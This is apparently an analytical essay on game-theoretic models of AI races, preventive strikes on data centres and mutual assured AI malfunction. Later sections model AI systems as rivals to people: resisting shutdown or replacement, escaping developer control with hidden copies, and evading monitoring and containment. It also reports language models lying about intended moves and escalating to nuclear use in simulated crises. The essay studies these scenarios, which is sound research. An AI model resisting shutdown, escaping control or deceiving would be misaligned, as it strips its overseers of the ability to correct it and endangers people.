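Economists and strategists have produced several models of AI races since 2025. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match people at most or all mental work. The models explain well why rivals might race when both would prefer not to, but most don't include the option to attack.

| Model | Players | What they choose | Can a player attack? |
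|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | A baseline or accelerated race to AGI | No |
| Tan | Two rivals | When to invest and deploy | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Race or pause | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two companies | Any speed from a pause to full speed | No |
| *The AI investment race* | Several companies | How much capital to commit | No |
| *The Adversarial Discount* | Attacker and defender | How much to spend on AI | Yes, by breaching computer systems |
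| Patell and Guest | Two states | One signals restraint, the other may start a war | Yes |
| Root | United States and China | Cooperate, sabotage or strike first | Yes |

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the expected harm from rushing, both are likely to rush, even if both would be better off going slowly. If the harm is greater, cooperation becomes more stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and reaches a similar result. If states fear catastrophe enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. If they fear it less, both may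 prefer a joint pause but still race because neither trusts the other to stop.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees that a larger catastrophe would restrain the race. If a disaster would ruin both rivals whoever caused it, the one that deploys first would suffer as much as the one that waits, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice and each rushes to be first. The papers differ mainly because Abraham and colleagues ask whether rivals would start a race, while Tan assumes they are already in one and each expects the other to deploy. Tan uses "preemption" to mean deploying a system early, not striking an enemy.

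The cost of racing also differs between these models. Tan's players make a one-off investment that they cannot recover. Fudenberg and Koh leave out the direct cost of development, so a pause in their model reduces risk but saves no money. They find that two companies with equal technology do better by keeping pace with safety research once racing is dangerous enough. With the values above, and safety research advancing at half the companies' top speed, the threshold is a disaster risk of about 5 per cent a year. A recurring cost of racing would make joint restraint more attractive, but each company could still be tempted to break it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

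Three of the models let a player attack, but they do not test costly peace. In *The Adversarial Discount*, both sides pay for AI and one attacks, but a breach does not end the rivalry, so it cannot end the spending. In Patell and Guest's games, a state may start a war because it fears its rival will become dominant, which is preventive war.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, comes closest to testing costly peace, but leaves out the yearly cost of staying in the race. In the simplest version of the model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. To test costly peace, a model would need to include the yearly cost, let a successful strike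 end it, and compare the saving with the damage from war.

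## Could states in an AI race come to prefer a decisive strike?

A state gains from ending a rivalry by force only if doing so saves more on arms than the war destroys. AI could change how much the rivals spend on arms, how much a war costs, how likely a victory is to end the rivalry, and how much the winner must then spend on guarding its gains. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, used the ordinary bargaining model and found that AI can affect the odds of victory, the costs of war, the rivals' demands and their uncertainty, often in opposite directions, so the model doesn't show whether AI makes war more likely. He left out the cost of peace, which AI could also raise or lower.

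Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, so the cost of war comes first.

### How much would a war cost?

AI can reduce a side's losses in war by replacing soldiers at the front with machines. Lindsay points out that if it does so for both sides, the bargaining range shrinks and war looks more attractive. But the same machines destroy more efficiently. In Ukraine both sides have used drones, and the war has become a long contest of attrition. A side that fights only with machines may also seem unwilling to suffer losses, so its threats are less credible, and its enemy may attack civilians instead of the machines.

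For nuclear powers, the larger question is whether AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang suggest that AI might do this by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work.

Fearon doubts all of this in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. A defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its submarines into lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. It can also choose its plans by tossing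 a coin in private, which no outside computer could predict. Even perfect missile defence would not be enough, since a state can smuggle a bomb into a city. Fearon admits that these answers would fail against an AI that could control the minds of generals, but he thinks nuclear weapons would then be a minor worry.

If he is right, the cost of a full war stays enormous. The rough calculation for the Cold War, using a discount factor of 0.95, put the cost of a nuclear war that permanently destroyed half of the rivals' output at 9.5 years of their total output. For such a war to cost less than peace, the rivals would have to spend half of their output on arming against each other every year, forever.

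A strike on a rival's data centres would save so little that even a slight risk of nuclear war would outweigh the saving, so a government would have to be almost certain that the strike would stay limited. If a fifth of AI investment counts as arming, the rivals spend about 0.2 per cent of their output a year on it, and ending that spending for ever would be worth 0.038 years of output. A 0.4 per cent chance of nuclear war would cancel that gain, even if the strike itself cost nothing. If half of AI investment counted as arming, the chance would have to stay below 1 per cent for the strike to be worthwhile.

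Nuclear deterrence makes war ruinous, but maintaining it adds to the cost of staying armed. Fearon expects that if AI weakened a state's ability to retaliate, the state would race to restore it, and he calls that race costly and possibly dangerous.

### Would a victory last?

The argument that a state could win quickly and permanently starts from AI that does AI research without human help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang calculate that if such AI sped up progress tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. A state with a slight lead at the start might soon be far ahead. They think it could gain what they call a strategic monopoly, which would upend the nuclear balance and let it decide its rivals' fate. AI surveillance could then make its rule very hard to overthrow. In costly-peace terms, such a victory would almost certainly be decisive, and the winner would spend little on guarding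 it.

But a lead in AI does not immediately give a state a lead in power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable price, and might sometimes fail. Fearon adds that a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions before it matters in a war. He also gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. A war that left the loser's government and nuclear weapons in place would not be decisive, because the winner would still have to arm against the loser.

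A strike on data centres would be even less decisive. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts attacks on American AI as effective if they delay it by at least six months. He thinks even nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across the United States, would set AI back by years, not end it. In the example used in earlier sections, two rivals spend 3 per cent of their output on arming against each other, and a war would cost them 40 per cent of one year's output. If a strike let both of them stop arming completely for two years, it would save only 5.6 per cent of one year's output. More likely, the victim would rebuild with better protection and both would spend more than before.

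The cost of guarding a victory could also grow. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, describes how an AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce after it is first demonstrated, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More and more actors then find the capability worth acquiring. Sytsma's subject is keeping dangerous AI from untrustworthy actors, but the same trend would make it harder for a state to keep a monopoly it had won by force. Suppose that guarding the monopoly cost 0.1 per cent of output in the first year, and that this rose by 0.1 per cent of output each year. The total would be 0.38 of a year's output in today's terms, which would cut the saving from war in the example from 0.57 to 0.19, well below the war's cost of 0.4.

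The cost of victory should include only the guarding that victory makes necessary. That excludes keeping AI weapons away from terrorists, which both rivals would have to do whether or not they fought each other. Cheap AI surveillance might also slow the rise in guarding costs, but nobody knows whether it would outweigh whatever pushes those costs up.

### Does AI favour the attacker?

The arming burden depends partly on whether AI helps attack or defence. Fearon guesses that it helps defence in wars over territory, because it improves firepower and the ability to find targets, and attackers have to cross open ground. Cyberattacks may also discourage both sides from starting a war, since neither can be sure its own systems will work. But he thinks a state that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's might gain a large advantage for a short time.

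Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, examine the balance across four contests that AI could change: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyberattack against cyber defence. An army could gain in one and lose in another.

AI infrastructure seems easier to attack than to defend. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that nobody can currently defend data centres above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that building them underground takes three to five times as long. An underground site would be very hard to enlarge, and spies or saboteurs could still get in, including during construction. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that an attacker can choose among laboratories, chip factories, power lines, software and researchers. Defending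 only some of them may achieve little, and a state pays for most of its defences in advance, whether or not anyone attacks.

AI could therefore make an invasion easier to deter but an AI industry harder to protect. That would add to the burden of arming without making war much more useful. In the models of deterrence, rivals arm heavily because the winner takes over the loser's resources. An attacker that destroys a data centre takes over no resources, so it gains only if its rival's progress was a threat.

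### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing an AI race depends on that vulnerability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would disable the project before it was finished, so a state that expects this has little reason to start. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim it already describes relations between the AI powers.

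A state would escalate in steps, first spying on the rival's project and then sabotaging it covertly, for example by tampering with training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack cooling systems or power plants with malware, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep the standoff stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states tell each other what these steps are, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections. It also recommends that they agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

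*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this situation a "threat of sabotage" regime and also says it could arise by default. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the whole arrangement would rest on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable.

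RAND researchers have been among the main critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), beginning with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect, because mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to attack a country that has not attacked it, over a danger it may have misjudged. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

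*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the last of these. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to keep working after an attack, so that rivals have less reason to try one. This is nearly the opposite of an agreement to stay vulnerable, which costs less but keeps a strike tempting. In the example, suppose that resilience raised the arming burden from 3 to 3.5 per cent of output and halved the chance that a war would be decisive. The expected saving from war would fall from 0.57 to 0.33, and peace would become cheaper than war even though it cost more than before.

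Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims so that readers can see which ones they disagree with. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China attacks.

| Claim | Main reason for doubt | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | Even superintelligence may not overcome nuclear deterrence | About 70% |
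| If so, China will attack American AI and delay it by at least six months | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up | About 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war | It may keep building in underground or scattered data centres, or think China is bluffing | About 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI down. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, though Delaney does not calculate this. Some of those cases would be wars, and in others the United States would keep building despite the sabotage.

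He also collects replies to the objections. Critics say that AI progress has no clear red line, because one side can enlarge its training runs a little at a time. Delaney answers that an unclear line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more aircraft if it knew that none would be shot down.

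### Fear of a rival's lead, or weariness with the race?

In Delaney's essay, states fight because they fear what a rival will do after it wins the race. He doubts that any promise the United States made before gaining a decisive lead would still bind it afterwards, since no other country could then punish it for breaking its word. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war. He mentions money only in passing, noting that the United States would need time, effort and money to protect its projects, and that China might catch up in the meantime. He does not count the yearly cost of staying in the race as a reason for either state to strike.

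Mueller calls preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race, and adds that a state that already has AGI might strike to keep its lead. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

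In August 2026, CNAS recommended that American policymakers rehearse deciding whether, when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents that does not represent the organisation's official views, described the report as suggesting strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first, and added that critics widely called the idea reckless. The report's summary is more cautious than that headline, but both give China's progress as the reason to strike, not the cost of competing with it.

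Iran has already attacked data centres for other reasons, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. Mueller had noted that rivals might hit AI targets in a war over something else, such as Taiwan, to hurt the other side's economy or army. Such attacks show that data centres have become military targets, but are not evidence for either motive.

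A government in an AI race might want to strike because it fears its rival's lead or because it wants to stop paying for the race. If it would still want to strike when racing cost nothing, it has the first motive. If it would still want to strike when neither side could ever pull ahead, it has the second. A government could have both.

The second motive depends heavily on the expected length of the race, because ending a race that is nearly over saves little. The table keeps the arming burden at 3 per cent of output and the war cost at 0.4 of a year's output. It also assumes that a war would certainly be decisive and that the winner would have nothing to guard, and both assumptions favour war.

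| How long the race would otherwise last | Saving from ending it now, in years of output | Arming burden at which war becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.08 | 14.8% of output |
| 5 years | 0.13 | 9.3% |
| 10 years | 0.23 | 5.2% |
| 20 years | 0.37 | 3.3% |
| For ever | 0.57 | 2.1% |

At 3 per cent, the race would have to last another 24 years before war became cheaper. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks that states will then need more than a few years to use it widely. If the race ended at either point, a war to avoid its cost would make no sense.

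Fear of a rival's lead has the opposite effect. Suppose two evenly matched states share a stake worth 1 a year, and one expects its rival to pull decisively ahead in three years. It would then get 0.1 a year instead of 0.5, a loss with a present value of about 6.5. The rival could offer its entire share until then, but that is worth only 1.9, and it could not credibly promise more generous treatment afterwards. If a war cost the declining state 0.2, it would fight, even if it saw only a 40 per cent chance of falling behind. By comparison, its half of the saving on arms would be 0.04.

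Fast progress in AI therefore makes states fear a rival's lead more and want to escape the cost of the race less. A long stalemate does the reverse. If neither state could ever pull ahead, the loss of 6.5 would disappear, while the saving on arms would grow to 0.57. CNAS describes a possible future in which both countries have AGI and still compete. In that future, a race that both had nearly finished could become permanent, and its cost would start to matter.

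The risk of nuclear war deters a state that fears falling behind much less than one that wants only to stop paying for AI. Each state would lose about 4.75 in a nuclear war that permanently destroyed half the stake. The state with a 40 per cent chance of falling behind would accept roughly a 10 per cent risk of such a war, while the other would accept at most 1 per cent. These figures depend on invented losses, and a government that dislikes gambling with its survival would accept less risk in both cases. But the gap is wide enough to explain why writers on AI and war concentrate on preventive attack.

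### Is lasting sabotage a costly peace?

MAIM would itself be a costly peace, even if nobody fired a missile, because it would waste resources every year. States would spy on each other's laboratories, prepare attacks on power and cooling systems, and defend against the same. Any sabotage they carried out would ruin training runs that might have been useful, and might delay benefits that both sides want, such as new medicines.

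Peace kept by the threat of sabotage might still cost less than the open race it replaces. Suppose the threat reduced the arming burden in the example from 3 to 1 per cent of output. If spying and sabotage wasted another 0.5 per cent, ending the rivalry by war would save 0.29 years of output, less than the war would cost. If they wasted 1.5 per cent, war would save 0.48 years of output, more than it would cost, even though the total burden of 2.5 per cent would still be lower than in the open race. Much depends on whether states only threaten sabotage or have to keep carrying it out.

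Coe argues that the United States invaded Iraq once containment had become more expensive than war. Under MAIM, each state would be containing the other. Fear of the rival's lead would explain why each state paid for containment, and the rising cost would explain why one of them stopped paying and went to war. Better cyber defences, underground sites and training spread over many places would make containment more expensive. Coe's model would lead one to expect the instability that *Against racing to AGI* predicts when only missiles would still work.

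Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They expect states that want the benefits of better AI to open their projects to verification. If that happened within a few years, the accumulated cost of sabotage would be small. An open-ended standoff is more dangerous, and MAIM sets no end date.

Coe assumed that the United States would rather fight than leave Iraq alone. That assumption fits the United States and China much less well, because a nuclear power that finds sabotage too expensive doesn't have to go to war. It can let its rival go ahead and rely on its own weapons to prevent conquest. Fearon in effect argues for that choice, since he thinks a rival with AGI would have only limited power to coerce a nuclear state. For a government that believes him, neither the rival's progress nor the cost of stopping it is a reason for war.

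## Could AI systems themselves prefer war to an armed peace?

An AI system that pursued its own goals could be a rival to people or to another AI system, rather than just a tool owned by a competing state. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) used the bargaining model to ask whether AI systems and people would fight.

### Goldstein's three causes

He considers AI systems that have about as much power as people, have goals that conflict with people's, and can predict what others will do and plan around it. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. Much stronger ones would not need strategy, just as people need none against an anthill. The systems in between could carry out cyberattacks or drone attacks, but would still have to weigh fighting against making a deal. They would not need a government to fight, since scattered systems could wage a guerrilla war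 inside an existing state.

Goldstein thinks three causes of war are especially likely in such a conflict. One is that the sides may disagree about who would win. Scores on AI tests cannot be converted into odds of victory, no such war has happened, and even developers understand little of how their systems reach decisions. Many people may also be certain of winning because they cannot imagine an AI system as an opponent.

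Power shifts are another cause of war. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. People therefore cannot trust them to keep a bargain once they are stronger. Some bargains would themselves shift power. AI systems that accepted an off-switch would become weaker, and people who let AI systems improve themselves would face a stronger rival.

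His last cause is a lack of focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river or the ban on poison gas. People spare an enemy's cities partly so that the enemy will spare theirs. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory to protect, so a limited war could become a total one.

### What the cost of arming would add

Goldstein leaves the cost of staying armed in peacetime out of his model. He writes that peace is better than war for both sides because it doesn't destroy resources. His introduction mentions money spent on guns instead of butter, but as a cost of going to war. Later he imagines AI systems taxing one another to fund police forces that might grow strong enough to resist small states. That would be arming in peacetime, but he describes it as a way for AI systems to learn to act together and never subtracts its cost from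 the value of peace. His short list of further causes of war covers hasty decisions, fear between groups and leaders who use AI systems as scapegoats, but not the cost of staying armed.

His example has the same bargaining range as the earlier one with a stake of 1, from 0.4 to 0.6, because war again destroys 20 per cent of the resources. The arming burden needed to eliminate that range depends on how long the damage lasts. If the war also destroyed a fifth of the resources in every later year, the two sides would have to waste about 21 per cent a year on arms before they preferred war. If it destroyed a fifth of only one year's resources and certainly ended the rivalry, a burden of just over 1 per cent a year would be enough, assuming a discount factor of 0.95 and a winner that no longer needed arms.

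The cost of arming also changes the effects of his three causes. Uncertainty about AI capabilities makes peace more expensive, because each side has to prepare for the worst. In the earlier deterrence example, each state had to spend 0.16 of its income on arms if an attacker needed five times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning, and 0.25 if it needed only four times. States that could not tell which ratio applied would have to spend 0.25 to be safe.

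Power shifts can raise the cost of staying armed until it exceeds the cost of war. Suppose a war would cost 0.4 of a year's output, and people and AI systems spend 1 per cent of output a year guarding against each other. Ending that spending for ever would be worth 0.19 of a year's output, so peace is cheaper. If the spending instead rose by 0.1 percentage points every year, because people had to keep up with more capable systems, ending it would be worth 0.55, and war would be cheaper.

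Missing focal points have the opposite effect. Goldstein illustrates them with a game in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If the stake is 1, the limited war destroys a fifth of it and the total war four fifths. Rivals who expect a total war therefore have more reason to accept a costly peace, although a total war is also more likely to end the rivalry for good.

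He focuses on evenly matched sides, which limits how much the cost of peace could matter. People would need to spend little to deter much weaker AI systems, and no amount of spending would deter much stronger ones. If AI capabilities keep growing, the period in which arming is both necessary and useful may be short. On the same assumptions as before, a rivalry that would otherwise last five years is worth ending by war only if arming takes more than 9 per cent of output a year. Fear of a stronger rival would usually become a reason for war before the cost of arming did.

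### Shutdown and trade

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) models the same conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other. Companies own their AI systems and can switch them off or reprogram them. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with 80 per cent overlap. The system would resist replacement because it could no longer pursue its goals, and people would respond by trying harder to shut it down. Each side attacks because of what the other will do if left alone. This motive would remain even if guarding against each other cost nothing, so it is closer to preventive war than to costly peace.

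The value of peace matters more in their remedy. They argue that a right not to be switched off would only move value from people to AI systems, and that people could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems improved. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue would let both sides gain from trade. They expect these gains, over the long run, to be worth far more than anything either side could gain by destroying the other.

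As in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, war would end trade, and the lost gains from trade offset the savings on arms. Suppose the arming burden is 3 per cent of output a year and trade is worth 2 per cent. War then saves only 1 per cent a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, that saving is worth 0.19 of a year's output, less than a war cost of 0.4. At a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth 0.99, so war is again the better choice. If trade were worth at least as much as the arming burden, war would not be worthwhile at any discount factor, because patience raises the value of future trade as much as it raises the value of future savings on arms.

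Trade does less to discourage war if the winner can keep the gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein address the worry that AI systems will stop needing people. Even if AI systems were better at every task, their time might be so valuable that they would gain by leaving some tasks to people. It is harder to answer the worry that people will stop needing a particular AI system, because people who defeated it might build a more obedient one and get much of the same work from it.

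Salib and Goldstein's proposal could also make deterrence cheaper. An AI system that already expects to be shut down has nothing to lose, so the threat of punishment cannot deter it. If it owned property, a court could fine it, and people might need fewer guards against theft or fraud. But Salib and Goldstein accept that a contract could not stop either side from destroying the other, because the destroyed side could not sue. Both sides would still need the arms they keep to guard against a decisive attack.

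### Costs that AI systems might not count

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI. It defines a conflict as costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome. By this definition an armed peace is already a costly conflict, since both rivals would prefer to disarm together. A war that ends the armed peace is costly too, even if both rivals prefer war to staying armed.

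They claim that capable AI systems might still get into conflicts that are costly by the systems' own standards. Costly peace is one way this could happen, because rivals may see that arming is wasteful and still have no safe way to stop.

They also claim that a war that is costly to people might not be costly to the AI systems fighting it. Suppose a war between two AI systems would cost 0.4 of a year's output, but three quarters of that is harm to people, which neither system cares about. The war then costs the two systems only 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.95, the arming burden at which war becomes cheaper than staying armed falls from 2.1 per cent of output to about 0.5 per cent. Two AI systems could therefore go to war over a burden too small to lead human governments to do so.

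### Patience, copies and merged goals

AI systems might also differ from states in how much they value the future. Political leaders grow old and many face elections, while an AI system could have goals that concern the distant future. The table shows the smallest arming burden that could lead very patient rivals to war if a decisive war caused them a one-time loss of 40 per cent of a year's output. The last column adds a permanent loss of 3 per cent of output.

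| Discount factor | Value today of saving 1 a year | Burden at which war is cheaper, one-off damage | Burden at which war is cheaper, with lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.04% | 3.0% |

The values in the last column never fall below the permanent loss of 3 per cent, however patient the rivals are, for the reason given in Powell's model.

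An AI system might also be very impatient. If its developer had a 20 per cent chance of replacing it each year, its effective discount factor would fall from 0.99 to 0.79, and the present value of saving 1 a year would fall from 99 to 3.8. Such a system would have little reason to fight to save the cost of arms, but it might still fight to avoid replacement, the motive Salib and Goldstein describe.

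An AI system can easily create more fighters by copying itself, but each copy that stands guard uses computing power that the system could use for its other goals. Copies therefore resemble weapons that need upkeep, and in Fearon's 2011 draft such weapons make a decisive war more attractive. Copying could also make war less damaging to AI systems, since one surviving copy would be enough to replace many lost ones.

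But the same ability could make a victory less decisive. In the earlier example, ending an arming burden of 3 per cent of output was worth 0.57 of a year's output, more than the war cost of 0.4. If there were a one-in-three chance that a hidden copy of the loser would survive and restart the rivalry, the expected saving would fall to 0.38, less than the cost of the war. The winner would also have to keep searching for copies, which would add to the cost of guarding its victory.

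Two AI systems might also be able to end a rivalry by merging into one successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. In Slantchev's two-period example, each rival expects 0.70 from an armed peace and 0.75 from war. If both armed in the first period and then merged on equal terms, neither would need arms in the second, and each would get 0.85, which is 1 minus the 0.15 spent on arms in the first period. They would save as much on arms as they would by fighting, but without the damage of war.

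But merging would not remove the rivals' distrust. Each would have to hand over its resources without knowing whether the other had kept some back, so a system that merged honestly could end up disarmed and facing a hidden army. The terms would also depend on each system's strength, so each would have a reason to arm before the talks, and one that was losing ground might attack before they began.

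Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI system might change its own goals to become better at cooperating and making promises. This would work only if others could observe at least part of its goals. A system that visibly cared about keeping its word could credibly promise to disarm. But Miller and colleagues note that the change could also make it better at threats and blackmail. A system committed to retaliating whatever the consequences might need fewer arms, but two systems committed to incompatible demands would have to fight.

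Similarly, readable code could show a rival that a system is not planning an attack, but it could also show the rival how to attack the system.

### Is restraining AI a kind of containment?

Developers already pay for monitoring and secure computers to keep AI systems within limits, and they lose the use of a system whenever they delay or withhold it. The measures Goldstein recommends, such as testing AI capabilities more closely and capping their growth, would increase both the spending and the lost use. Restraining AI systems resembles the American containment of Iraq, which also used resources every year to stop the other side from becoming dangerous. Coe thinks that containment ended in war because it had become too expensive.

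A developer might, for example, stop training a system that had got around its limits until it had added safeguards. It would lose about 4 per cent of a year's training in a two-week pause. If it had to pause for two weeks every year for ever, the future pauses would together be equivalent to losing 38 weeks of training today, at a discount factor of 0.95.

The comparison with Iraq is weak, however, because a developer can switch off its own system.

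| | Iraq, 1991–2003 | AI system under its developer's control | AI system that has escaped control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of restraint | Sanctions, bases and patrols, including the harm to Iraqis | Monitoring, pauses and delayed products | Constant searching and defence |
| Ways to end that cost | Invade, or accept a nuclear-armed Iraq | Switch the system off, or loosen the limits | Destroy every copy, or accept the system |
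| What the restrained side can do | Wait, cheat or fight | Try to get around the limits | Wait, cheat or fight |

Switching off a system costs its developer the money the system would have earned, which is far less than a war would cost. The developer therefore has options besides restraining the system forever or fighting it at ruinous cost. If restraint becomes too expensive, the developer is more likely to loosen the limits, especially if its competitors have not paused. In Coe's model, this would be like the United States leaving Iraq alone, which he assumed it would never do.

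A developer may also be able to avoid the yearly cost of repeated pauses by investing once in safeguards that make later pauses unnecessary.

Coe also counted Iraq's losses as part of the cost of containment. It is unclear whether a pause deprives today's models of anything they value. If future systems did lose something, people would have no obvious way to compensate them, since AI systems cannot own property. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose would give people something to offer them.

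The choice between war and armed peace becomes much closer if an AI system can keep running outside its developer's control. People would then have to search for copies and protect their networks year after year, and the system would have to hide and defend itself. Ending the rivalry would take an attack, which might miss some copies. Even then, both sides would have to expect the rivalry to last a long time before its cost alone could justify the attack.

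### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers can't yet observe a rivalry of this kind, but they can have language models simulate one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a full nuclear attack. Before choosing, each assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move and announced its own intended move, which could be a lie. The more aggressive side usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game outright.

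Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline would win. The table's columns on wins exclude the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
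| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. This probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the options above that level are threats. The games reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule under which a nuclear move could accidentally become more extreme, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme option. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, and only a quarter of nuclear moves led the rival to de-escalate.

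These results do not test costly peace, because the models did not have to pay for their arms. They had no budget and bought no weapons, and their forces lost strength only in combat. Two leaders who never attacked could have kept their whole armies until the game ended, so war could not have saved them any military spending.

The models also had other reasons to fight in the game. They were told in some scenarios that backing down would cost a leader its allies, and in one that the side that hesitated would face total annihilation. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found models arguing that they should act before the balance shifted, which is the reasoning behind preventive war.

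In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, students fought more when they expected a longer future, while GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when time was short. Its median peak of escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale that ends at 1,000. This difference doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because the incentives differed. The students could save on arms in later rounds by fighting early, whereas GPT-5.2 had nothing to save and a deadline made a losing position final. Payne also cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few to support all his findings firmly.

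He also describes a 2025 study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them. The models' explanations referred to how long the game might last. But players in a standard repeated Prisoner's Dilemma choose only whether to cooperate, so they cannot fight a decisive war to end the cost of the rivalry.

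Both studies also asked models to role-play. How a model acts as a president in an invented crisis is weak evidence of how an AI system would pursue its own goals.

A direct test would be to have language models play McBride and Skaperdas's game, in which a fight ends the payments for arms. An experimenter could raise only the price of arms and see whether the models fought more often. The experimenter would have to disguise the game, because the models may have read about the original in training.

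## Which agreements could lower the cost of peace?

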